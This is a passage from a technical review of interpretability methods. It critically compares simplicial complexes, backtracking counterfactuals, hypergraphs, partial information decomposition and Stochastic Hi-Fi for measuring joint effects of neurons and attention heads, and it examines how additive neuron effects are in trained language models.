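The four larger simplices come from two joint suppressions, each listed in two orders. One pair is $(X_+, Q_1, Q_2)$ and $(Q_1, X_+, Q_2)$. Suppressing $X_+$ and $Q_1$ together moves the input horizontally towards the second quadrant, as suppressing $X_+$ alone does, so these two simplices are not evidence that the neurons have a joint effect beyond that of $X_+$ alone.

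The complex also lacks the simplex that a reader would most expect, with $X_+$ and $Y_+$ as sources and $Q_1$ as target. Bleher describes this as a missed AND gate, since a point is in the first quadrant only if both coordinates are positive. Moving the input horizontally doesn't affect $Y_+$, so there is no edge between the two sources and the method never tests them together. But $Q_1$ isn't an AND gate in the sense used for ablations, because on first-quadrant inputs it adds $X_+$ and $Y_+$, so zeroing them would show no interaction. The conjunction depends on inhibition from $X_-$ and $Y_-$, which are inactive on those inputs.

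Bleher acknowledges that the test checks whether suppressing the sources together has an effect, but doesn't compare that effect with those of suppressing each source separately. Sources whose effects simply add can therefore pass as easily as sources that combine as an OR. Subtracting the separate effects would be harder here than with ordinary ablation, because suppressing A by changing the input may also change B.

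The second handcrafted network has three first-layer neurons that each mix both coordinates. Bleher had hoped that polysemantic neurons would stand out by belonging to many simplices. But across the four complexes, the neuron for the fourth quadrant belonged to the most maximal simplices (those that aren't faces of a larger one), with 14. The six neurons that mix coordinates belonged to two to seven each.

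### Trained and untrained networks

Training produced much larger complexes, the largest with 365 simplices, compared with at most 23 in the handcrafted networks. Some reached dimension four. These counts overstate the number of distinct joint effects. The 365 include 120 four-dimensional simplices, which is the number of ways to order five neurons. A single group of five could therefore account for all 120, with only five distinct combinations of sources and target to test.

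Randomly initialised networks provide a control. The table gives the total number of simplices, including the eight single neurons, for the architecture with four neurons in its first layer.

| Quadrant | Handcrafted | Trained | Three untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 24 | 48, 100, 10 |
| 2 | 22 | 220 | 370, 419, 8 |
| 3 | 22 | 132 | 62, 38, 20 |
| 4 | 22 | 38 | 10, 27, 58 |

Five of the twelve untrained complexes are larger than the trained complex for the same quadrant. For the other architecture, all twelve are smaller, but the largest still has 327 simplices. Bleher concludes that size and dimension don't show that a network learned the structure. One likely reason is that the inputs have only two coordinates, so the states the network can reach have at most two dimensions. Suppressing one neuron therefore tends to change many others, whether or not the network is trained.

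The face requirement also makes the larger counts fragile. In one trained complex, correcting for multiple tests removed six edges. This cut the number of higher-dimensional simplices from 196 to 62, because the method no longer tested anything that depended on those edges.

The complexes do contain some information about the task. For inputs near the border between two quadrants, the complex resembled the complexes of those two quadrants more than those of the other two. This held at all four borders in both handcrafted networks and at three of the four in each trained network.

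Bleher also compared the edges in the handcrafted networks' complexes with circuits from ACDC, edge attribution patching (EAP) and two versions of EAP-IG, which averages the gradient along a path from the corrupted input to the clean one. Only forward edges between connected neurons can appear in both a complex and a circuit, and these were four of the ten edges in the first network. In 26 of 32 comparisons, the circuit contained every such edge in the complex. Agreement was weaker in the other direction, with 103 circuit connections missing from the complexes. Of these, 68 started at neurons that were inactive on every input in the set and so couldn't be suppressed. The comparison doesn't test the higher-dimensional simplices, which have no counterpart in a circuit graph.

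### Whether backward links are causal

The network has no connection from $Q_1$ back to $X_+$, so zeroing $Q_1$ would leave $X_+$ unchanged. The backward edge exists because the method models what the input would have been if $Q_1$ had been silent, instead of the effect of zeroing $Q_1$.

Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) contrasts it with the usual interventional kind. An intervention overrides one variable's function and keeps the background conditions, so only variables downstream can change. Backtracking keeps all the functions and changes the background conditions, so upstream variables can change too.

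In their example, $Y = X + U_Y$ and $Z = X + Y + U_Z$, where $U_Y$ and $U_Z$ are background conditions, and the observed values are $X = 1$, $Y = 2$ and $Z = 2$. If an intervention had set $Y$ to 3, $X$ would still be 1 and $Z$ would be 3. With backtracking, $X$ might have been 2, which makes $Z$ 4, or $X$ might have been 1.5, which makes $Z$ 3.5. Backtracking therefore gives no single value for $Z$ without a rule for choosing among background conditions. Bleher's rule is to change the input as little as possible at each step.

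The choice of rule affects which links appear. At the input (2, 1), $Q_1$ is 3. The smallest movement that lowers $Q_1$ reduces both coordinates, so $X_+$ and $Y_+$ both fall. If only $x$ could change, it would have to fall to −0.8 before $Q_1$ became silent, and $Y_+$ would stay at 1, so the link from $Q_1$ to $Y_+$ would disappear. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (De Aguas and Jullum, 2026) develops this kind of restriction, in which the researcher decides which background variables may vary.

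They also point out that a backtracking question can be impossible to answer because no permitted background produces the required state, as happens in the second handcrafted network. On about half of the fourth-quadrant inputs, one first-layer neuron has activation $a$ and the fourth-quadrant neuron has activation $2 - a$, so no nearby input sets both to zero, though ordinary ablation could.

The two kinds of counterfactual can also agree. De Aguas and Jullum show that an intervention on some variables can reproduce a backtracking result if all the relevant effects of the changed background pass through those variables and a further compatibility condition holds. Moving the input from (2, 1) to (0, 1) silences $X_+$ and changes no other first-layer neuron, so it has the same effect on $Q_1$ as zeroing $X_+$. The link from $X_+$ to $Q_1$ is causal in the usual sense, but the link from $Q_1$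 to $Q_2$ isn't, because moving the input affects $Q_2$ without going through $Q_1$. Suppressing $Q_1$ directly would not change $Q_2$.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues regard interventional and backtracking counterfactuals as suited to different tasks, and consider backtracking useful for diagnosis. A directed simplicial complex can likewise help describe which activations occur together when inputs change, but it is unreliable for predicting what will happen if an engineer edits a neuron.

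### Hyperedges for joint mechanisms

Hyperedges can also be causal in the usual sense. Enouen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Higher-Order Causal Structure Learning with Additive Models*, use a hyperedge for a set of causes that act together on one effect. In their model for continuous variables, each variable is a sum of functions of such sets, plus random noise:

$$X_j = \sum_{S} f_S(x_S) + \varepsilon_j.$$

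If every set $S$ has one member, the causes contribute separately. A function that can't be split in this way needs a larger set. For binary inputs, AND is $ab$ and OR is $a + b - ab$, so both need the hyperedge {A, B}, while a sum needs only {A} and {B}. The hypergraph therefore distinguishes a sum from a gate but doesn't show whether the gate is AND or OR. Enouen and colleagues describe it as more detailed than a causal graph but less detailed than a full structural causal model.

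Their hypergraphs also include every subset of a hyperedge, but only by convention, and the function for a subset can be zero. They therefore allow a pure three-way product, whereas Bleher's search would have to find the product's faces first.

Finding such hyperedges from passive observations is hard. Enouen and colleagues generated 10,000 observations of 30 variables and compared several methods with the trivial guess that there are no links. Only their own method beat the guess when the data contained two-way products, with 107 errors compared with 115, and no method beat it when the data contained three-way products. Researchers who study neural networks can intervene, which helps, but they can't apply the theory unchanged because it assumes random variation in each variable, while a network's components are exact functions of earlier ones.

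### Hypermatrices

*Higher Structures in Deep Learning*, from September 2026, proposes changing the mathematics of neural networks as well as their description. Its basic tool is the hypermatrix, an array with any number of indices. An ordinary matrix can record which pairs of nodes share an edge, and an array with three indices can record which triples share a hyperedge. The standard illustration of a three-way relation that doesn't reduce to pairs is the Borromean rings, three loops that can't be pulled apart although no two of them are linked.

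One application extends the dot product, which measures the similarity of two vectors, to three or more:

$$\langle x, y, z \rangle = \sum_i x_i\, y_i\, z_i.$$

Roberts and colleagues measured how similarly image classifiers scored groups of images during training. They recorded the class scores for 5,000 images and replaced positive scores with 1 and negative ones with 0. The similarity of a group is then the number of classes with a positive score for every image in it. Around the time the models began to overfit, the average similarity of larger groups rose sharply, while the average for pairs did not. The pattern appeared in two kinds of model and on two datasets.

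Testing every group was infeasible, so the method builds larger groups from the most similar smaller ones. This can fail with the original scores, because three vectors can have a higher joint similarity than two of them have as a pair. The vectors (1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1, −1) have a dot product of 0.1, but adding (1, 1, −1) raises it to 0.3. Converting the scores to zeros and ones prevents this, because adding an image can then never increase the similarity. Like the face requirement, this makes the search manageable by ruling out effects that appear only in larger groups.

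The spikes are weak evidence for replacing circuit graphs because they concern similarities between images, not the joint effects of components on an output. The contrast with pairs may also be partly due to selection, since the larger groups come from the most similar smaller ones, while the average for pairs isn't restricted this way.

The second application is a new architecture, the neural hypernetwork, whose neurons can multiply inputs before adding them. For example, a neuron with inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ might compute

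$$w_1\, a + w_2\, bc + w_3\, abd$$

and then apply an activation function. Each product has its own weight, so some joint effects would be visible in the wiring. Others would still come from the activation function, as they do in ordinary threshold units. Roberts and colleagues suggest evolutionary search for finding good designs but report no trained hypernetworks.

### Hyperedges for hidden common causes

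In an older use in causal statistics, a hyperedge represents an unmeasured cause. *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (Evans, 2014) starts from a causal graph in which some variables are hidden. It keeps the ordinary arrows between visible variables and uses a hyperedge to join visible variables that share a hidden cause.

Suppose a hidden coin toss determines three visible variables, so that all three are 1 half the time and all three are 0 otherwise. Three independent hidden causes that each affect only two of the variables can't produce this pattern. A graph that joins each pair of variables with a hidden common cause is the same whether there is one shared cause or three pairwise ones, but a hyperedge joining all three variables distinguishes the two cases. Evans proves that no class of ordinary graphs on the visible variables can represent all such models, however many types of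 edge it has, because the number of models grows faster than the number of graphs. An ordinary graph can represent them if it has a node for each hidden cause, just as extra nodes turn a hypergraph into a factor graph.

Like Bleher's hyperedges, these form a simplicial complex, but for a simpler reason. A hidden cause of three variables is also a common cause of any two of them, so the faces need no separate test.

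Researchers can read every activation in a neural network. If their graph includes the input and all the components, there are no hidden causes and Evans's construction reduces to an ordinary directed acyclic graph. But most circuit graphs leave components out. In a graph that shows only attention heads, an omitted MLP layer that feeds three of them is a hidden common cause, and a hyperedge among the three would be appropriate. The same applies to a feature that a learned dictionary has missed.

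The quadrant network shows how this sense differs from Bleher's. If a researcher hides the inputs and the first layer, the four quadrant neurons share hidden causes, so one hyperedge joins them all. Setting $Q_1$ by hand removes it from that hyperedge and leaves the other three neurons unchanged. Bleher's link from $Q_1$ to $Q_2$, by contrast, represents a change in $Q_2$. A hyperedge that joins every visible variable is compatible with any pattern of activations among them, so it gives no information about how they work. The researcher can learn more by measuring the first layer and drawing its connections.

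## The view that information should be split into unique, redundant and synergistic parts

An interaction score is a single number, so redundancy and synergy can cancel out in it. Partial information decomposition (PID), which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, measures them separately. It divides the information that two sources carry about a target into what only one source provides (unique), what either source provides (redundant), and what only the two together provide (synergistic).

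### Four parts and three equations

Mutual information, written $I$, is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. It is usually measured in bits, and seeing the result of a fair coin toss gives 1 bit. For sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a target $Y$, the four parts must satisfy

$$\begin{aligned} I(Y;X_1) &= \mathrm{Un}_1 + \mathrm{Red},\\ I(Y;X_2) &= \mathrm{Un}_2 + \mathrm{Red},\\ I(Y;X_1,X_2) &= \mathrm{Un}_1 + \mathrm{Un}_2 + \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Syn}. \end{aligned}$$

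In simple cases these equations settle the matter, as long as no part is negative.

| Target | $I(Y;X_1)$ | $I(Y;X_2)$ | $I(Y;X_1,X_2)$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit: $X_1 = X_2 = Y$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit redundant |
| Exclusive or (XOR) of two fair coins | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit synergistic |
| $Y = X_1$, with $X_2$ an unrelated coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit unique to $X_1$ |

But there are four unknowns and only three equations. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives

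$$C = I(Y;X_1) + I(Y;X_2) - I(Y;X_1,X_2) = \mathrm{Red} - \mathrm{Syn}.$$

This quantity, the co-information, fixes the difference between redundancy and synergy but not their sizes. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) gives an example. The target is three fair coins, $Z_1$, $Z_2$ and $Z_3$, and $N$ is a fourth coin. The first source contains $Z_1$, $Z_2$ and the XOR of $Z_3$ and $N$. The second contains $Z_2$ and $N$. The natural reading is that $Z_1$ is unique to the first source, $Z_2$ is redundant and $Z_3$ is synergistic, at 1 bit each. The first source carries 2 bits about the target, the second carries 1 bit, and together they carry 3 bits, so $C$ is 0. The equations therefore also allow 2 bits unique to the first source, 1 bit unique to the second, and no redundancy or synergy.

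### Choosing a redundancy measure

Researchers supply the missing equation by defining one of the parts, usually redundancy. Williams and Beer's measure, $I_{\min}$, finds the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about each value of the target, then averages the results. The minimum-mutual-information (MMI) measure sets redundancy to the smaller of $I(Y;X_1)$ and $I(Y;X_2)$. Halder and colleagues use a third measure, BROJA, which defines unique information by searching over all joint distributions that preserve each source's relation to the target.

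Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, show how far such measures can disagree. Every decomposition without negative parts has the form

$$\mathrm{Red} = \max(C,0) + \delta, \qquad \mathrm{Syn} = \max(-C,0) + \delta,$$

where $\delta$, the overlap, is an amount that moves out of each unique part and into both redundancy and synergy. MMI makes $\delta$ as large as possible. A method called Hi-Fi makes it zero. For an AND gate with fair-coin inputs, the results in bits are as follows.

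| Measure | Redundant | Unique to each input | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| $I_{\text{dep}}$, based on maximum-entropy models | 0.082 | 0.229 | 0.271 |
| BROJA, $I_{\min}$ and MMI | 0.311 | 0 | 0.500 |

All the measures give at least 0.189 bits of synergy, but some assign unique information to each input and others assign none. The measures at either end of the range can be wrong. In the example with three target coins, Hi-Fi misses both the redundant bit and the synergistic one. If the target is instead two independent coins and each source is one of them, MMI and $I_{\min}$ both give 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, although the sources share no information.

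None of the five measures distinguishes between the AND and OR gates used to describe circuits when the inputs are fair coins. Swapping 0s and 1s turns one gate into the other, and the measures depend only on probabilities, so both gates get the same parts. Yet the gates' interactions under ablation have opposite signs. The decomposition averages over all inputs, whereas the ablation result describes what happens when both inputs start at 1.

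### A synergistic core in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied a version of PID to several families of language models. They had each model write 100 tokens in response to prompts of six kinds, from grammar correction to imaginative writing. At every token, they recorded the size (L2 norm) of each attention head's output. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, they recorded the experts' outputs instead.

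They then used integrated information decomposition, which extends PID to more than one target. For components A and B, it decomposes what their values at one token reveal about their values at the next:

$$I(A_t, B_t;\, A_{t+1}, B_{t+1}).$$

The present values can hold information in four ways (redundantly, uniquely in A, uniquely in B, or synergistically), and so can the next values, which makes sixteen parts. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured synergy as the information that is synergistic at both steps, and redundancy as the information that is redundant at both. They averaged each measure over all the pairs that include a head, ranked the heads by each average, and subtracted one rank from the other.

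The most synergistic heads were in the middle layers, while redundancy dominated the early and late layers. The same pattern appeared for the experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. In Pythia-1B, whose published checkpoints span its training, the pattern was absent at first and emerged gradually. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare this pattern to the human brain, where earlier work found more synergy in regions associated with complex thought than in sensory and motor regions.

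They also ablated heads or experts in order of synergy, which changed the models' predictions more than ablating them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic 25% of components reduced accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, more than adding it to random components, and adding it to redundant components reduced it least. They then fine-tuned half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs for each way of choosing the half. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave higher accuracy than training a random half (Hedges' $g$ of about 1.4) or the redundant half (about 5.0). With supervised fine-tuning, there was no significant difference.

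Hedges' $g$ is a difference in means divided by the standard deviation, which here reflects variation between runs. A value of 5.0 means that the runs hardly overlapped, but the gain in accuracy could still be small. A more serious problem is that the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, so comparing them with random heads from the whole network doesn't separate the effect of synergy from that of depth. A comparison with less synergistic heads from the same layers would separate the two.

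### What recorded synergy says about causes

The ablations are evidence that these heads matter, but not that they work together, because the researchers didn't measure interactions. The claim that they work together is therefore based on the recorded activity.

That activity can look synergistic without any interaction. Suppose A and B each store one random bit, copy it forward at every step and never affect each other. Each gives 1 bit of information about the pair's next state, and together they give 2. As with the two independent coins, MMI gives 1 bit of synergy. The result is more extreme with all sixteen parts. The usual extension of MMI sets the information that is redundant at both steps to the smallest of the four amounts that one component gives about one next value, which is 0 here. The information that is synergistic at both steps is then 2 bits, offset by negative parts elsewhere.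 Two heads whose output sizes persist independently could therefore rank as highly synergistic.

It isn't entirely clear which measure the study used. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give the formula for $I_{\min}$, but according to a later work that shares an author with theirs, they used MMI. Both measures give the same result for the independent coins, so the concern applies either way.

The data also leave out much of what a circuit describes. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using the size of a head's output is a simplification. A name mover that copies "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another may produce outputs of the same size. Their time step runs from one token to the next, but the whole IOI circuit, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one, runs while the model computes a single token.

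Better recordings would not remove the problem. If C is the XOR of two fair coins A and B, then each of the three variables is the XOR of the other two, and the synergy is 1 bit whichever one is the target. The synergy therefore can't show which variable the system computes from the others. Redundancy is also ambiguous. Two heads that always carry the same bit are fully redundant even if later layers read only one of them. An ideal backup head, whose output is constant until another head fails, carries no information in the intact model, so it has no redundancy with the head it can replace. Van Santen and colleagues conclude that claims about mechanism, such as two sources acting jointly, need assumptions from outside the distribution.

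### Stochastic Hi-Fi

Interventions can provide some of what the recordings lack. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, adapted Hi-Fi to trained models in a method called Stochastic Hi-Fi. For a set of components $C$, let $L(C)$ be the average loss when the members of $C$ keep their own values and the method replaces all the others with values from a chosen background distribution. The gain from adding component $i$ is

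$$g_i(C) = L(C) - L(C \cup \{i\}).$$

The method finds three gains for each component: the minimum over all contexts $C$, the standalone gain $\pi_i = g_i(\emptyset)$, and the maximum. From these it defines

$$U_i = \min_C g_i(C), \qquad R_i = \pi_i - U_i, \qquad S_i = \max_C g_i(C) - \pi_i.$$

$U$ is the unique contribution, $R$ the redundant one and $S$ the synergistic one, and they add up to the maximum gain.

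This method distinguishes the two gates. Let the loss be minus the output, and use 0 as the replacement value. For an OR gate, adding A lowers the loss by 1 when B is absent and by 0 when B is present, so A's profile $(U, R, S)$ is (0, 1, 0). For an AND gate, the reductions are 0 and 1, so the profile is (0, 0, 1). For a sum in which each input supplies half, the profile is (0.5, 0, 0). But with only two components, $R$ and $S$ are the positive and negative parts of their ordinary interaction. The method can add to what that interaction shows only when there are three or more components, because a component can then be redundant in one context and synergistic in another.

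Aghilar and colleagues prove their main theorem for three-input parity. The inputs and the replacement values are fair coin flips, the model computes parity perfectly, and the loss is the squared error. If any input is replaced, the output is wrong half the time and the loss is 1/2; if none is replaced, the loss is 0. Keeping an input's value therefore reduces the loss only when the other two are also kept, and then by 1/2, so each input's profile is (0, 0, 1/2).

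Existing scores for pairs do worse on three-input parity. "Faithful" scores, which use only the pair's own interaction, return 0. "Projective" scores, such as the Shapley interaction index, average the pair's interaction over contexts. That interaction is 0 without the third input and ±1/2 with it, so these scores return ±1/4, which looks like a weak interaction between two inputs.

The theorem is a good argument against relying on pair scores, but a three-way interaction score would also detect the effect, at ±1/2, and would identify the three inputs responsible. The profile (0, 0, 1/2) doesn't show which inputs interact, and each input to a two-way XOR has the same profile. Aghilar and colleagues describe the theorem as showing an exact failure in one minimal case, not a universal impossibility. In their tests on data whose eight inputs had known roles, the method recovered unique contributions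 well (a correlation of 0.98) and the synergy of pairs nearly as well (0.91). It was much worse at recovering redundancy, with correlations of 0.19 for single inputs and 0.26 for pairs.

### Ten heads and 1,024 subsets

Aghilar and colleagues applied the method to ten heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They measured the logit difference for all 1,024 subsets of these heads, replacing the outputs of the heads outside each subset with their averages on other sentences. They repeated this for five samples of prompts. Some of the results are below.

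| Head | Role | $U$ | $R$ | $S$ | Standalone gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 | −0.052 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 | +0.153 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 | −0.235 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | +0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 | +0.467 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 | +0.369 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 | −0.020 |

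They describe L9H9, L10H0 and L4H11 as nearly invisible to patching because their standalone gains are small or negative. But a head's standalone gain is the effect of restoring it while the other nine remain ablated, whereas noising measures the effect of removing it from the intact model. L4H11, for example, was among the 26 highest-scoring heads when Vaidyanathan and colleagues used noising.

The gain also differs from the usual denoising score, in which L9H9 ranked first of all 144 heads. Denoising inserts the head's clean output, whereas Aghilar and colleagues only stop ablating the head, so it computes its output from whatever reaches it. As a name mover, L9H9 then gets no signal from the ablated S-inhibition heads. Its low standalone gain shows a real joint effect, since it depends on other heads, but standard patching does find it.

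The word "redundant" can mislead too. Adding L9H6 raises the logit difference by at most 0.191 in any context, yet its $R$ is 1.368 because $U$ is negative. In the worst context, adding the head lowers the logit difference by 1.214. Aghilar and colleagues keep the sign because they see it as evidence of backup behaviour, but it may equally reflect harm that depends on the context. When they extended the analysis to all 26 heads of the circuit, they found strong redundancy between the S-inhibition heads and the negative name movers, the groups whose positive interactions reflected conditional harm rather than backup.

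For each pair, the method reports the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy found in any context, and some of these results fit earlier findings. Induction and S-inhibition heads averaged 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy, which matches the AND-like interactions already found between them. The duplicate-token head and the induction head, which detect repetition by different routes, had no synergy and a redundancy of 0.226.

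Other results depend on which heads are in the analysis, because the values describe a head's role within the chosen set. Aghilar and colleagues predicted that heads with the same role would be mainly redundant, and report that they were. But with ten heads, synergy was higher than redundancy among both the name movers (0.272 and 0.165) and the S-inhibition heads (0.200 and 0.039). With 26 heads, redundancy was slightly higher in both groups, and L9H9's own synergy rose from 0.586 to 2.560.

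### The background distribution

The replacement values can matter even more. In the parity example, suppose the three inputs are all 1 and the method replaces missing inputs with 0 instead of a fair coin flip. The output is then correct with one or three inputs present and wrong with none or two. Adding an input raises accuracy by 1 when no others are present, lowers it by 1 when one other is present, and raises it by 1 when both are. The input's profile changes from (0, 0, 1/2) to (−1, 2, 0), so the same function on the same input goes from purely synergistic to having no synergy.

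Aghilar and colleagues reply that the background is part of the question, so researchers should justify their choice, report it and try alternatives. For their tabular data, they compared fair coins with values resampled from the data. $R$ and $S$ shifted by about 0.1 on average, and by almost 0.2 on the data with eight inputs. They report no such comparison for the IOI heads.

### Three or more sources

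PID itself has deeper problems with larger groups of sources. Each part, or "atom", is labeled with the smallest groups of sources from which the information is available. With three sources there are 18 atoms and 7 equations, and with four there are 166 atoms and 15 equations.

The standard counterexample uses two fair coins, A and B, and their XOR, C. The three variables are the sources, and the target is all three together, which contains 2 bits. The value of A is available from A alone or from B and C together, so the atom for information available in both of these ways contains 1 bit. The same is true for B and C, so these three atoms already add up to 3 bits. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, conclude that PID should stop requiring the parts to add up to the whole. For such three-variable systems, they propose subtracting one of the three equal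 atoms from the total. Another option is to assign −1 bit to some other atom, but it is hard to say what this negative information would be. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026), a review of the field, reports Johannes Rauh's diagnosis that the example contains 1 bit of redundant information that isn't shared and so belongs to no particular atom.

*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) shows that the conflict exists for every number of sources from three up, and needs only the assumption that independent sources share nothing about a target made up of both. The paper also proves that three ordinary properties of information can't all hold in PID: that no part is negative, that relabelling the values changes nothing, and that redundancy about a pair of targets equals redundancy about the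 first plus redundancy about the second once the first is known.

Two sources are enough to see why. Let the sources A and B be fair coins, and let the targets be A and the XOR of A and B. If A is the first target, the redundancy is 0 because B gives no information about A. Once A is known, source A gives no further information about the XOR, so the redundancy is again 0. If the XOR is the first target, the redundancy is 0 because neither coin alone gives any information about it. But once the XOR is known, either coin determines A, so the redundancy is 1 bit. The total is therefore 0 bits when A comes first and 1 bit when the XOR comes first.

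*Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) argues that the problem lies in the labels themselves, because two systems can have identical atoms and different totals. The XOR example is one such system. In the other, the target is three independent coins. The first source holds the first coin. The second holds a random bit, and the third holds the XOR of that bit and the coin, so the last two sources reveal the coin only together. The other two coins follow the same pattern with the sources' roles rotated. Both systems have the same three atoms of 1 bit each, but the XOR system contains 2 bits in total and the coin system contains 3. A measure with negative atoms could still tell them apart, but its atoms would no longer match the meaning of their labels.

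Only some of these results affect the work on language models. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues decompose only pairs, so the problems specific to three or more sources don't arise, though the choice of measure still matters. Stochastic Hi-Fi doesn't use the atoms, so its $R$ and $S$ need not belong to any consistent decomposition. Van Santen and colleagues tested the information-theoretic version of Hi-Fi on random distributions with three or four sources. In 21% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of distribution, no decomposition with only nonnegative parts had zero overlap for every pair.

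### Decomposition as a test for emergence

Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. They apply the idea to attention heads, groups of AI agents, and people working with AI. They reply to supporters of hypergraphs and simplicial complexes that these structures show where interactions occur but not whether they are redundant or synergistic. They accept that no redundancy measure is best for every purpose, and recommend checking results with more than one.

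Comparing measures helps only if they can disagree. One of Riedl and Rosas's tests decomposes the information that two components give about their joint future, and counts any synergy as a sign that the system can support emergence. The study of AI agents they describe used the measures MMI and $I_{\min}$. Under both, the two components that each store a bit and never interact would pass the test with 1 bit of synergy.

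Their argument about people and AI is more careful on this point. They look at questions that the AI can't answer alone, where its answers carry almost no information about the outcome. MMI gives the largest redundancy possible in a decomposition without negative parts, so if that redundancy is close to zero, all such measures nearly agree on the synergy. A negative co-information is also safe evidence of synergy, because every such measure then gives a synergy at least as large as the co-information's absolute value. For pairs of attention heads, researchers could report the co-information first and treat any further synergy as a consequence of the measure they chose.

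## How large joint effects are in trained networks

If the effects of a network's components nearly add up, a list of edge scores loses little. Many methods assume that they do. For example, *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) predicts the effect of ablating any set of components by adding up one fixed score per component, though it says it is unclear beforehand why this should work in a highly nonlinear network. In some measurements the effects add up almost perfectly, while in others the damage from ablating components together is twice the sum of the separate damages, or only a fifth of it. This range reflects both real differences between networks and differences in how researchers measure.

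### Every subset of twelve neurons

The most thorough evidence for near-additivity comes from *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026). Yavuz selected groups of 12 MLP neurons and measured the effect of intervening on all 4,096 subsets of each group. The main experiment used two-hop questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz patched in the neurons' values from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and measured the margin, the logit of the final answer minus the logit of the intermediate one. When the margin falls below zero, the answer flips from "Scar" to "Simba".

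| Model | $R^2$ of additive fit | Slope | Interacting pairs | Questions with disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 4 of 726 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.89 | 0.80 | 7 of 726 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 11 of 660 | 7 of 8 |

The additive fit predicts each subset's effect by adding up the effects of its individual neurons and multiplying the sum by one slope. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in effects between subsets that the fit explains. A slope of 0.8 means that a subset's effect is typically about 80% of the sum of its neurons' individual effects.

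The small number of interacting pairs is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yavuz counts a pair only if its interaction exceeds both 5% of the full group's effect and three times the noise floor. The noise came from low-precision arithmetic and reached 0.5 logits, so some pairs counted only if their interaction exceeded 1.5 logits.

Many interactions below the threshold can add up. Suppose all 12 neurons have the same effect alone, and each of the 66 pairs has the same small negative interaction. A slope of 0.8 then requires each interaction to be only about 7% of one neuron's effect, or 0.9% of the full group's effect, so no pair would reach the threshold. The additive fit would still have an $R^2$ of about 0.90, but patching all 12 neurons would have 37% less effect than the sum of their single effects. A good additive fit and almost no interacting pairs are therefore compatible with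 a substantial joint effect, although other patterns of interaction could also produce Yavuz's figures.

The choice of neurons also favours additivity. Six of the 12 had the strongest measured individual effects, and the other six had the next strongest estimated effects. Yavuz acknowledges that this selection may miss neurons that matter only in combination, such as perfect backups.

In an earlier experiment in the same work, the effects were even closer to additive, but the group of neurons seemed to carry nothing specific to the question. Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capitals by choosing between two cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, with an $R^2$ of 0.99, a slope of 1.00 and no interacting pairs. Replacing the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because those activations hardly varied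 between questions. Zero ablation had removed a nearly constant signal that the model relied on, so the additivity of its effects is little evidence of how the model identifies a capital.

### How interchangeable subsets can have additive effects

In many of the two-hop questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. This can happen without any interaction in the margin, even though it looks like an OR gate. Suppose the clean margin is 2, patching any one of six neurons lowers it by 0.8, and these effects add exactly. Patching any three neurons then lowers the margin to −0.4 and flips the answer, so neurons 1, 2 and 3 are one flipping subset and neurons 4, 5 and 6 are another.

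If the clean margin is 4 instead, five neurons bring it only to 0, which is a tie. Flipping the answer now takes all six, so there are no disjoint flipping subsets, although the neurons' effects on the margin are the same as before. Yavuz's results fit this explanation. Among the questions that the full group could flip, disjoint flipping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 with a clean margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. (Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for one model.)

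The interactions in this example also depend on the metric. The clean margin is 2, and every interaction is zero when measured on the margin. But if the researcher records only whether the answer flips, all single neurons and pairs score 0 and each of the 20 triples scores 1, so every triple has an interaction of +1. The single-neuron margin scores and the clean margin are enough to predict every flip, but they don't show whether disjoint subsets use different mechanisms.

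### Additive and non-additive searches for heads

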